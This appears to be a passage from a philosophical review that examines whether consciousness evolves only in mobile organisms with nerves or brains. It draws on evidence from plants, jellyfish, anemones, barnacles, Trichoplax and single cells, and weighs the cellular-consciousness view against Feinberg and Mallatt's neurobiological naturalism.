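Veit's argument makes it unlikely that plants would benefit from consciousness, but it does not prove that they could not. To support a firm conclusion, defenders of step 2 have to show that feeling could not be a net benefit to any sessile organism. Homeostatic feelings could help an animal that only opens and closes its shell. Plants choose between alternatives, trade one need against another and prepare for future conditions. If feeling helps animals with such tasks, we cannot assume that it would be useless to a plant merely because the plant stays in one place.

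Even if feeling would benefit plants, that is very weak evidence that they feel anything. Grass would often benefit from running away from a cow, but no grass has evolved to run. Evolution can only build on the variations that arise, and the value of a new trait depends on how much it adds to what the organism already has. Plants already have hormones, calcium signals, internal clocks and local responses that deal with water, light, wounds and salt. Feeling could spread among them because of its usefulness only if it improved on those systems, and nobody has yet found a plant behaviour that the known kinds of mechanism seem unable to produce.

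## Whether the animals that move most are the ones that seem conscious

Animals are a better test of the argument from adaptive benefit than plants. Nobody agrees on what a plant with feelings would do, but biologists have proposed observable markers of consciousness for animals, which range in mobility from corals to swifts. If consciousness evolved because it helps organisms that move about, the markers should appear in mobile lineages, though not necessarily all of them, since useful traits don't always evolve. Lineages that have always stayed put should lack the markers, and one that had them would count heavily against the argument.

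### Two criteria and three groups of animals

Feinberg and Mallatt use separate criteria for two kinds of experience. For feeling good or bad, they require a demanding form of operant learning, in which the animal learns a new behaviour that uses its whole body, as a rat does when it learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. Mallatt and colleagues call this double evidence of emotion, because the food first attracts the rat and the rat later acts on its memory of the food. In *Subjectivity "Demystified"*, Feinberg and Mallatt argue that an animal that remembers a reward or punishment in this way "must have felt them in the first place". That doesn't follow, since an animal could store a useful record of an event it never felt.

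The other criterion concerns sensory images. In many nervous systems, neighbouring points in the world or on the skin send signals to neighbouring neurons, so the neurons form a map. *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* assumes that an animal consciously experiences a single image of its surroundings if it has such maps for several senses and they converge in its brain. In the vertebrate midbrain, for example, a map of the visual scene lies near the surface, with maps of touch and sound beneath it. These maps line up, so an animal can turn towards a rustle as well as a flash.

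The same animals meet both criteria: all vertebrates, all arthropods and the cephalopods. Mallatt and colleagues conclude that consciousness evolved separately in each group, because the last common ancestor of the three probably had no brain. They add that the criteria "have little to do *per se* with locomotor ability", yet identify the most mobile groups of animals. They take this as independent support for the idea that consciousness can evolve only in highly mobile organisms.

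*Consciousness in Jawless Fishes* notes that Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker, unlimited associative learning, picks out nearly the same animals as Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first of those criteria also tests for advanced learning.

### How much movement the criteria assume

The first criterion depends on movement. An animal can show that it has learned a new whole-body behaviour only by moving its whole body, so an animal fixed to a rock would fail even if it had feelings. In the same way, a researcher who tested hearing by asking people to sing back a tune would wrongly conclude that people who can't speak are deaf.

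This problem has already arisen with human patients. Fitch and colleagues mention people with brain damage who seem unresponsive but are still aware. In a well-known case from 2006, researchers asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis while they scanned her brain. The scan showed activity like that of healthy volunteers who did the same. The test required no movement, but it did require her to understand the instruction, so it wouldn't work on a barnacle.

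The second criterion, having maps, is more independent of movement. Researchers find maps by tracing nerve pathways and recording from neurons, which they could do in an animal that never moved. But Mallatt and colleagues treat maps as a sign of consciousness because animals would use them to guide their movements. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* adds that maps evolved because it helps an animal to know exactly where something is. In the midbrain, the deepest layer maps how far the animal has to turn to face its target.

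Fast animals would need good maps whether or not they felt anything. A fish that takes 30 centimetres to stop will hit a rock it can sense only 10 centimetres ahead. If it can see the rock from two metres away, it has time to choose a way round. Speed therefore favours long-range senses and brains that can process what they detect, so we would expect mobile animals to meet the second criterion even if maps had nothing to do with feeling.

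The survey is good evidence that animals that move quickly and precisely tend to have elaborate brains and to learn well. It supports step 2 only if we have some other reason to think that such brains and learning involve feeling. Mikhalevich describes the general difficulty in *Consciousness at sea*. If biologists knew what consciousness was for, they could look for it in lineages that had faced the same problem. But to find out what it is for, they need to compare conscious and unconscious species, which requires markers they can trust.

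### A wider comparison

Coombs and Trestman made a much larger comparison in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* (2024), recording the presence or absence of 35 traits in 17 animal lineages. Nine of the traits occurred in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods and in at most one other lineage. One was a top speed of at least one metre per second. The others were flexible limbs, sharp eyes, eyes that move, layered visual areas in the brain, a sense of rotation in three dimensions, unlimited associative learning, building things, and returning to a fixed home after foraging.

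Only four of the 17 lineages have members that reach one metre per second. They are the three cognitively complex groups and the cnidarians, which include jellyfish, corals and anemones. Of the 680 ways to pick three lineages out of 17, only four fall entirely within the fast group. If speed had nothing to do with complex cognition, the probability that all three complex groups would be fast would therefore be 4 in 680, or about 0.6%.

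This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Coombs and Trestman started from the premise that these three lineages have complex brains and cognition, and they left out any trait that one of the three lacked, such as colour vision, which molluscs lack. Speed could stay on the list only if all three had it, so the finding is that just one of the other 14 lineages was as fast. Each lineage is also scored by its most impressive members, so cnidarians count as fast because of box jellyfish, although corals stay fixed in place.

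Coombs and Trestman kept consciousness out of this analysis, but in their 2025 reply to critics, *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, Trestman argues that the results support the hypothesis that all three groups are conscious. Trestman had suggested building and returning home as signs of consciousness because an animal that does these things has to relate the layout of its surroundings to its own body. But an animal can't return home unless it leaves, so returning home has the same problem as Feinberg and Mallatt's first criterion. Merker also objected in a commentary that there is too little evidence that all three groups have unlimited associative learning, and Coombs and Trestman largely accept this.

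The comparison contains one better test, because it includes close relatives that live differently. Close relatives share most of their ancestry, so a difference between them is more likely to reflect their way of life. Some bristle worms swim and hunt, while others live in tubes or burrows. Segmented worms as a whole have four of the nine rare traits, and most of these come from the mobile kinds. The direction of change is less clear, since fossils suggest the worms' nervous systems became simpler several times.

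### Animals that don't fit neatly

The nematode *C. elegans* crawls about all its life, and Mallatt and colleagues treat it as the standard example of an animal that isn't conscious. If they are right, movement is not enough for consciousness. This is compatible with the argument from adaptive benefit, which claims only that consciousness needs movement. But its defenders then have to explain which kinds of movement make consciousness worthwhile, since crawling towards food evidently doesn't. The example is also open to doubt, since researchers class the worm as unconscious largely because it lacks the markers of consciousness.

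Snails and sea slugs are harder to classify. They are among the slowest animals that travel, yet the pond snail can learn chains of associations, which is one part of unlimited associative learning. Birch and colleagues know of no experiments that test whether these animals can learn about compound stimuli, and they call the claim that snails lack unlimited associative learning "very tentative". Some sea slugs and snails also have a circuit that labels what they sense as good or bad and helps them remember it. Feinberg and Mallatt suspect that this circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings, whereas Mikhalevich thinks it seems to meet Godfrey-Smith's criterion for them. If snails turned out to be conscious, consciousness would still be linked to movement, but not to speed.

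The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* is the most interesting case, because it swims and steers by sight without a central brain. It is about as big as a fingernail and hunts tiny crustaceans among mangrove roots. Its skin is one cell thick, so bumping into a root is dangerous. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* explains that when the jellyfish sees a root, it pulses faster and contracts its bell unevenly, which turns it away. *Setting the Pace* describes a nerve that runs around the bell and helps connect its four pacemakers. Each pacemaker, called a rhopalium, has six eyes and roughly a thousand neurons.

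The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) reports that a team led by Jan Bielecki and Anders Garm showed that these jellyfish can learn. The team put them in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. In murky water, a root that looks faint is normally far away, so at first the jellyfish swam too close to the wall and hit it. Over seven and a half minutes, their average distance from the wall grew by about half, they made four times as many successful turns away from it, and they touched it half as often.

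The team then cut out single rhopalia and moved faint grey bars towards them. The rhopalia did not respond until the team paired the bars with weak electrical pulses, which imitated the signal from a collision. After that, the bars alone made the rhopalia send the signals that would turn the animal away. Five training sessions were enough, and rhopalia that received the bars and pulses separately did not learn, according to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*.

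*Associative learning* (2023), a commentary published with the study, says that nobody had convincingly shown operant conditioning in cnidarians before. The jellyfish still fall short of Feinberg and Mallatt's criterion, though, because they already knew how to turn away from roots and learned only when to do it. The result also resembles Grau's findings in rats, since rhopalia detached from the jellyfish learned by themselves. If box jellyfish are not conscious, an animal can swim, steer by sight and learn from its collisions without feeling anything.

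Sea anemones, which are cnidarians like jellyfish, live almost fixed in place. In 2021, the review *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* found only one report of associative learning in any cnidarian. It described an anemone that had learned to expect a shock after a light, but later researchers had failed to replicate the result. In *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, Botton-Amiot, Martínez Serra and Sprecher (2023) gave starlet sea anemones a light and a shock at the same time. After training, 72% pulled in their tentacles in response to the light alone, while anemones in the control conditions did not learn the association.

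This is only Pavlovian learning, which Mallatt and colleagues don't count as a sign of consciousness. But it shows that an animal can seem to lack an ability only because no one has run good experiments. Corals have the same kind of nerve net, and biologists know much less about what they can learn.

Bivalves vary in how much they move. Oysters cement themselves down and mussels hold on with threads, but many scallops swim by clapping their shells together. A scallop can have up to 200 small eyes, each with a mirror that focuses light. It has no head, and its nervous system consists of several clusters of neurons. Coombs and Trestman place bivalves near the bottom of their scale of complexity, but score them as a single class, so the scale can't show whether scallops differ from oysters.

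Scallops could provide a good test, because the rock scallop of the Pacific coast of North America swims when young and then cements itself to a rock for life. If moving about favours better learning, free-swimming scallops should learn better than adult rock scallops.

Barnacles are the hardest case for the three-group result. They are crustaceans and therefore arthropods, all of which Feinberg and Mallatt consider conscious. The fixed adult has a small brain and shuts its shell when a shadow passes over it. But it has little chance to learn a new whole-body behaviour, so the claim that it meets the first criterion must rest on what its relatives can do. If adult barnacles are conscious, only the careful version of step 5, limited to organisms that never move about, can be right. If they aren't, the markers follow movement even within a single group, but Feinberg and Mallatt's claim about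 all arthropods is too broad.

| Animals | Movement | Nervous system | Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates, most arthropods, cephalopods | Travel, many of them fast | Complex brain | Meet both |
| Adult barnacles | Fixed, but the larvae swim | Small brain | Included as arthropods, but doubtful |
| Snails and sea slugs | Crawl slowly | Linked clusters of neurons | Not included, but the evidence is thin |
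| *C. elegans* | Crawls | About 300 neurons | Does not meet them |
| Box jellyfish | Swim and steer | Four nerve centres, no central brain | Do not meet them, but learn to avoid obstacles |
| Scallops | Many swim in bursts | Clusters of neurons | Not included |
| Mussels and oysters | Fixed | Clusters of neurons | Not included |
| Sea anemones and corals | Fixed or nearly so | Nerve net | Do not meet them, but one anemone learns simple associations |

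The table fits the claim that moving about is necessary for consciousness to evolve, though barnacles are the main doubtful case. But it fits almost as well with the claim that consciousness needs a complex brain, whatever the animal does with it. An animal with a complex brain whose lineage never moved about would distinguish the two claims, but there doesn't seem to be one.

### Rival places to draw the line

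Mallatt and colleagues say that consciousness can only *evolve* in highly mobile organisms, so a barnacle could have inherited it from swimming ancestors and kept it. Movement is not sufficient for consciousness on Feinberg and Mallatt's account, in which nematodes and box jellyfish move about without it.

Humphrey limits consciousness to birds and mammals. This excludes octopuses, which move around, so on his view movement is not sufficient for consciousness. It could still be necessary, because no bird or mammal lives fixed in place, but it would explain very little about which animals are conscious.

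The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues against trying to draw a line between conscious and non-conscious animals yet. In 2024 she pointed out that researchers could use the usual markers to argue that even *C. elegans* is conscious, though most of them assume it is not. She thinks deciding which animals are conscious requires a secure theory of consciousness, which nobody has. Until there is one, she proposes that researchers adopt the hypothesis that all animals are conscious and ask in what ways they are. Mikhalevich describes Andrews's related proposal to start with the features that convince people that familiar animals are conscious and use them to find further markers in unfamiliar ones.

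If Andrews's hypothesis is true, an animal doesn't need to move about to be conscious. But she offers it as a guide for research, not as a finding. It could encourage scientists to study animals they now ignore, as they largely ignored learning in anemones. Its weakness is that it is hard to say what evidence would lead anyone to give it up.

*Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* objects to sharp lines for another reason. Nervous systems and behaviour evolve gradually, so consciousness probably didn't appear suddenly either. If so, it would be more useful to ask whether more mobile animals are more conscious. But a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. Water cools steadily and then freezes, and consciousness might likewise appear suddenly as a nervous system gradually becomes more complex.

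One kind of experiment could help decide between Humphrey's view and Feinberg and Mallatt's. Fitch and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. When researchers showed a face to one eye and a house to the other, the monkeys alternately pressed and released the button, and people in the same situation report that the two images alternate. If researchers could train fish, bees and octopuses to signal what they see, they could look for cases in which an animal signals that it saw nothing but still uses the information, as people with blindsight do. Finding such cases only in birds and mammals would favour Humphrey, while finding them in fish, bees and octopuses too would favour Feinberg and Mallatt. The result would not be conclusive, because Humphrey could reply that the signals show only which information an animal can use to make a report.

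To test whether consciousness requires an animal to move around, researchers need a marker of consciousness that an animal can show while staying in place. Several parts of unlimited associative learning would do, because a single response can reveal them. By pulling in its tentacles, an anemone could show that it had learned to respond to a light and a vibration together but not to either alone, or that it had linked a light to a shock that came some time after the light went out. An anemone would be a better subject than a barnacle, whose ancestors moved about as adults. Anemone larvae swim, but adult anemones have probably lived attached to the sea bed or buried in it for more than 500 million years. If an anemone passed all these tests, the most natural way to defend the argument would be to deny that this kind of learning is a sign of consciousness, which would also weaken the case for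 consciousness in bees.

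## Whether the argument shows that nerves or a brain are required

Even if consciousness helps only organisms that move about, the argument still needs step 6, the claim that flexible movement of the whole body requires nerves or a brain. *Hydra* and anemones have a nerve net but no brain, so a good reason to think that movement requires nerves may be no reason to think that it requires a brain.

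### Why a moving body might need nerves

*An option space for early neural evolution* (Jékely, Keijzer and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) compares two explanations of why nervous systems evolved. The input-output explanation is that nerves evolved to connect the senses to the parts of the body that act. Some sponge larvae can steer by light without neurons. They swim by beating their cilia, and some of their light-sensitive cells also carry long cilia that work as rudders. But every rudder needs its own light sensor. With nerves, a few sensory cells can control the cilia of the whole body.

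According to the internal coordination explanation, making a large body act as a unit is the harder task. Keijzer, van Duijn and Lyon (2013) propose in *What nervous systems do* that early nervous systems organised a sheet of muscle under the skin. Neighbouring cilia synchronise by themselves because each one pushes the water around the next, but muscle cells are not coordinated this way.

The zoologist Carl Pantin had argued in the 1950s that a nerve net solves this problem by carrying signals faster than muscle cells can pass them to one another. Suppose a jellyfish's bell is 10 centimetres across and each part of it contracts for half a second. If the signal spreads from muscle cell to muscle cell at 2 centimetres a second, it takes five seconds to cross the bell, and one edge relaxes long before the other contracts. If a nerve net carries the signal at 50 centimetres a second, it crosses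 in a fifth of a second, and the whole bell contracts together.

The skin brain thesis of Keijzer and colleagues describes a nerve net rather than a brain. Keijzer (2015), in *Moving and sensing without input and output*, suggests that the net began as a sheet of cells that could contract and send chemical signals to their neighbours. Some cells then grew long fibres that reached distant parts of the sheet. Neurons could gather into a brain only later, once these fibres let them work at a distance from the muscles.

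Jékely and colleagues think that both explanations are probably needed. They point out that all animals with nerves have muscle, and all animals with muscle have nerves except the myxozoans, tiny parasites related to jellyfish. This is good evidence that nerves and muscle evolved together, but animals that stay fixed in one place also use muscle, to close openings, move tentacles and release eggs. The starlet sea anemone uses it to push food along its gut. Nervous systems also control digestion, growth and the change from larva to adult. An animal fixed to a rock can therefore need nerves for many of the same reasons as one that swims.

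Neither explanation requires the animal to feel anything. Arendt (2021), in *Elementary nervous systems*, argues that single cells could already detect stimuli, tell good conditions from bad and retain some memory before nerves existed. Nerves let cells do these things together, which became more valuable as bodies grew. Arendt concludes that the earliest nervous system was probably a nerve net. These accounts explain why a large, muscular animal would need a nerve net. To show that it also needs a brain, a defender of step 6 has to return to arguments like Merker's, about animals with many moving sense organs and competing needs.

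### Moving without neurons

Many organisms move around without neurons. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in short runs and then tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It compares the concentration of food molecules with the concentration a few seconds earlier and tumbles less often when it has risen, so on average it drifts towards food. It finds a suitable temperature in the same way, according to *Thermotaxis in an apolar, non-neuronal animal*.

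Ciliates are larger single cells that swim with cilia. When *Paramecium* bumps into something, calcium flows into the cell and reverses the beat of its cilia, so it backs away, turns and swims on. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped ciliate, usually stays attached to a surface. If something irritates it repeatedly, it may bend away, reverse its cilia, contract, and finally let go and swim off. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described this sequence more than a century ago, and researchers who repeated the experiment in 2019 found a similar order, though individual cells varied.

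The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several centimetres and crawl a few centimetres an hour. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* notes that it habituates, meaning it gradually stops reacting to a harmless stimulus. In one experiment, slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. They hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed as quickly as they would have without the quinine.

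The most important case for step 6 is the placozoan *Trichoplax*, because it is an animal with many cells. It glides over algae and stops to digest them. Senatore, Reese and Smith (2017), in *Neuropeptidergic integration of behavior in Trichoplax adhaerens, an animal without synapses*, made it stop by applying a small protein-like molecule. Cells near its edge seem to make a similar molecule, probably when they detect algae. Nikitin, Romanova and colleagues (2023), in *Amino acids integrate behaviors in nerveless placozoans*, recorded slow rhythms in its movement and feeding, with cycles of about one to eight minutes. These rhythms depend on substances such as glutamate and GABA, which also carry signals between neurons in other animals.

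Size matters because molecules take far longer to spread over long distances. The time a molecule needs to diffuse a distance *x* is roughly:

*t* = *x*² / 2*D*

Here *D* measures how fast the molecule spreads. For a small molecule in water, *D* is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres a second, so it crosses a bacterium 2 micrometres long in about 4 thousandths of a second. It takes about 17 minutes to travel a millimetre and more than a day to travel a centimetre. A bacterium can therefore coordinate itself by diffusion alone, while a larger organism has to pump fluid, relay signals from cell to cell or use electrical signals.

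Davidescu, Romanczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Growth produces coordination trade-offs in Trichoplax adhaerens*, measured how coordination in *Trichoplax* changes with size. They filmed 58 animals between 0.2 and 2 millimetres across and scored how closely the cells moved together, from 0 for complete disorder to 1 for cells moving as a unit. Larger animals scored lower. The team then simulated the animal as a sheet of self-propelled particles connected by springs. The simulation matched the real animals only when the springs were just strong enough to keep the sheet on the border between order and disorder. Stiffer springs kept even large sheets in order, but the team suggests that an animal on the border responds better to its surroundings.

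*Trichoplax* travels about 5 micrometres a second, or less than 2 centimetres an hour, and the larger animals without nerves, such as adult sponges, mostly stay put. This supports a narrower version of step 6, that large animals need nerves to move quickly and in a coordinated way. The limit is partly physical, so we would expect it in other lineages too. But the narrower version doesn't exclude small organisms that move flexibly without nerves. A defender who wants to exclude *Stentor* has to argue that its choices are too simple for feeling to help, and that argument rests on its behaviour rather than its lack of nerves.

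### What plant signals can do

Plants send electrical signals over long distances, mostly through the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar. Mallatt and colleagues compare these signals with nerve impulses. The travel times in this table are calculated from the speeds they give.

| Signal | Speed in metres a second | Time to travel 1 metre | Time to travel 1 millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal nerve impulse | 0.5 to 100 | 0.01 to 2 seconds | 0.00001 to 0.002 seconds |
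| Plant action potential | 0.04 to 0.6 | 1.7 to 25 seconds | 0.002 to 0.025 seconds |
| Plant wound signal | About 0.001 | About 17 minutes, if it got that far | About 1 second |

Signal speed alone doesn't separate plants from animals, since the fastest plant action potentials travel slightly faster than the slowest nerve impulses. The human pain fibres that cause a slow ache after an injury carry impulses at only 0.5 to 2 metres a second. Slow signals would stop a tree from reacting quickly as a whole, but they needn't stop a patch of tissue the size of a bee's brain from combining information.

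A bigger difference is how plants use the signals. A plant action potential releases salts from the cell, and water follows them, which helps to control the cell's water pressure. A nerve impulse barely changes the cell's salt and water balance. Wound signals are the closest plant equivalent to the nerve signals that lead to pain. Each one lasts more than five minutes and fades as it travels, and the plant can't produce another for ten minutes to several hours. A neuron firing ten times a second sends 6,000 impulses in ten minutes, and it can signal how strong a stimulus is by firing faster or slower. This is good evidence that plants have no pain system that works like ours.

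Mallatt and colleagues also look for feedback. In human brains, areas that receive a signal send signals back to the areas it came from, and most researchers on animal consciousness think consciousness depends on extensive feedback of this kind. Nobody has recorded electrical feedback in phloem. Some supporters of plant consciousness have suggested that cross-links between strands of phloem might form a network like a brain's. But seedlings and the youngest parts of stems lack these cross-links, even though they do much of the bending and searching that supporters cite as signs of consciousness.

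František Baluška and others place a "brain-like command center" in the root tip instead. In maize, growth pushes all the cells out of this zone about every 4.7 hours, and new cells take their place. A stable network of connections could hardly form there, though a chemical pattern could persist despite the turnover, much as a candle flame keeps its shape.

These comparisons give us little reason to think that plants combine information as brains do. But Mallatt and colleagues acknowledge that biologists understand electrical signals far less well in plants than in animals, so we can't be sure that plants lack feedback. Finding it would be only weak evidence that plants feel, because circuits in the spinal cord have feedback too. Someone could also say that plants have slow experiences that need neither neurons nor electrical feedback. The table doesn't rule this out, but we would need some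 other way to tell whether it is true.

### The claim that every cell feels

The psychologist Arthur Reber, Baluška and their colleagues reject step 6. They argue that every living cell is conscious, a view they call the Cellular Basis of Consciousness. In *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) look for the source of this consciousness in structures that cells share, such as the membrane and the protein skeleton inside the cell.

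Reber, Miller and colleagues also argue from benefit. In *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023), they write that bacteria learn, remember, find their way and make decisions. They think it unlikely that evolution produced each of these abilities separately in unfeeling cells, and more likely that the first cells were already sentient and used this one capacity for all of them. On their view, plants and fungi inherited this sentience. If feeling was useful from the first cells onwards, it could have evolved before there were animals that hunt and flee.

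They similarly argue that plants, which anaesthetics affect as well as animals, would not spend resources on systems that respond to these drugs if they felt nothing. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, answer that anaesthetics act on membrane channels and other parts that plant cells use for ordinary purposes. Plants also make some anaesthetics themselves, but they keep them in sealed compartments and release them when an attacker breaks the cell, so the substances deter animals and don't relieve the plant. The argument wrongly assumes that a plant's sensitivity to a drug must have been selected for its own sake, whereas human nerve cells, for example, respond to nicotine without having evolved to detect tobacco.

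The abilities of single cells also have simpler explanations. The cells that Tweedy and colleagues studied in mazes were following a gradient they had created themselves. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues say that a few chemical reactions explain how bacteria steer, and that there is no convincing evidence that bacteria learn by association. Some bacteria seem to anticipate a change in oxygen when the temperature changes, but natural selection can produce this response if the two usually change together.

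These explanations remove the main reason for thinking that a bacterium feels. But Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the reactions leave "no place for consciousness". A chemical explanation doesn't rule out feeling in bacteria any more than it does in plants.

Another reply is that human consciousness depends on the brain in particular. Damage to certain parts of the brain can change or remove consciousness, and electrical stimulation of the brain can produce sensations and memories. Someone who loses a leg loses billions of cells but remains just as conscious. Reber could answer that the cells in the leg had experiences of their own, which the patient never shared. The medical evidence can't refute this, since it shows only that the patient's own consciousness depends on the brain.

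But this answer makes it harder to explain why each person seems to have a single mind. If trillions of cells in a human body are conscious, we need to know how their experiences relate to the one the person reports. According to Mallatt and colleagues, Reber has suggested that the cells handed some of their consciousness over to the nervous system when it evolved, while keeping their own. Nobody has described how this could happen or how to test it. The same problem arises within a single plant cell if, as Baluška and colleagues have proposed, it combines the consciousness of four ancestral cells, including those that became its chloroplasts and mitochondria.

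Reber and colleagues reply by asking their critics what neurons do to produce consciousness that other cells can't do, and say they have never seen a good answer. The question is fair, and they admit that they can't yet explain how the parts of a cell produce feeling either. But the lack of an explanation for how neurons produce consciousness isn't evidence that bacteria feel.

### Evolving with nerves and needing them

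If the cell view is wrong, consciousness on Earth may have evolved only in animals with nervous systems. But the claim that consciousness needs a nervous system also covers anything engineers might build, so it needs a different kind of support.

If consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, as Mallatt and colleagues think, no single brain plan is necessary. Birds support the same conclusion within the vertebrates. Mikhalevich writes in *Consciousness at sea* that biologists long underestimated birds because their brains lack the layered cortex of mammals. Biologists now think that a differently built region of the bird brain works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and decisions.

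All three lineages use neurons, but this isn't strong evidence that consciousness requires them. Their common ancestor probably already had neurons, so each lineage's brain evolved from the same inherited material. Comparing the lineages can show that consciousness is possible with different brain structures, but it doesn't test whether consciousness is possible without neurons.

Neurons may have evolved twice. Scientific American reports evidence that comb jellies, which have neurons, branched off from other animals before sponges, which don't. If so, either the ancestor of all animals had neurons and sponges lost them, or comb jellies evolved theirs separately. Two origins would suggest that neurons are a good way to coordinate a body, but we still wouldn't know whether anything else could produce feeling.

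Showing that consciousness is useful wouldn't tell us whether it requires nerves or a brain. Vertebrates carry oxygen in their blood with haemoglobin, which contains iron, while octopuses use haemocyanin, which contains copper. Not every substance would work, but we learn which ones do from chemistry, not from the fact that animals need oxygen. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, an article on the ethics of reviving brains after death, comments that "because it does not involve a neuron" is not an entirely convincing reason to deny that a system is conscious, though it still treats theories based on neurons as the most plausible.

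The answer also depends on what counts as a neuron. Jékely and colleagues define a neuron as an electrically excitable cell that influences other cells and has specialised projections, such as long fibres. They note that without the projection requirement, some conducting tissue in plants might qualify. *The premetazoan ancestry of the synaptic toolkit* adds that many of the components that characterise neurons also occur outside animals. So a theory that ties consciousness to neurons has to specify which of their features matter.

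Feinberg and Mallatt have such a theory, which they call neurobiological naturalism. They hold that consciousness is a natural product of life that emerges only when a nervous system becomes complex enough. The nervous system must have many kinds of neurons in several levels of processing, with signals passing back and forth between the levels. It must also have features such as memory and the sensory maps that Mallatt uses as a marker. On this theory, a nerve net isn't enough. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues similarly say that consciousness needs "a brain of threshold complexity".

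Feinberg and Mallatt don't say where the threshold lies, and it can't be just a number of neurons. A fruit fly larva's brain has about 3,000, fewer than a box jellyfish has in its four nerve centres, yet Feinberg and Mallatt count all arthropods as conscious and exclude jellyfish. The human cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, but people born without one are conscious. The arrangement of neurons must matter more than their number. But if fast feedback between many levels is what matters, some other material might provide it. To show that consciousness needs neurons, Feinberg and Mallatt also have to show that living cells contribute something no other material could.

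Godfrey-Smith suggests a clearer reason why it would matter what a system is made of. Besides sending signals from cell to cell, nervous systems produce large-scale rhythms and electrical fields that spread through the tissue, and he thinks experience may depend partly on these. If so, a computer that copied only the pattern of signals between neurons might feel nothing.

But neurons aren't the only source of large-scale electrical patterns. In *Modeling spontaneous activity across an excitable epithelium*, de Wiljes, van Elburg and colleagues (2015) simulated a sheet of excitable cells that signal to one another chemically, and patterns of activity spread across the whole simulated body. Defenders of Godfrey-Smith's idea would need to explain what is special about the patterns in brains. A good place to start is the evidence that brain rhythms change when people lose consciousness, as under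 anaesthesia, though this doesn't show whether the rhythms produce experience or merely accompany the processing that does.

If either theory is right, an oak isn't conscious because it lacks the right kind of tissue, regardless of the benefits or drawbacks feeling would have for it. If consciousness instead depends only on what a system does, an organism without nerves could be conscious if it did the right things by other means. The evolutionary argument could still help explain why animals that hunt and flee evolved complex brains and oaks didn't, but it can't show which features of those brains produce feeling, or whether anything without them could feel.
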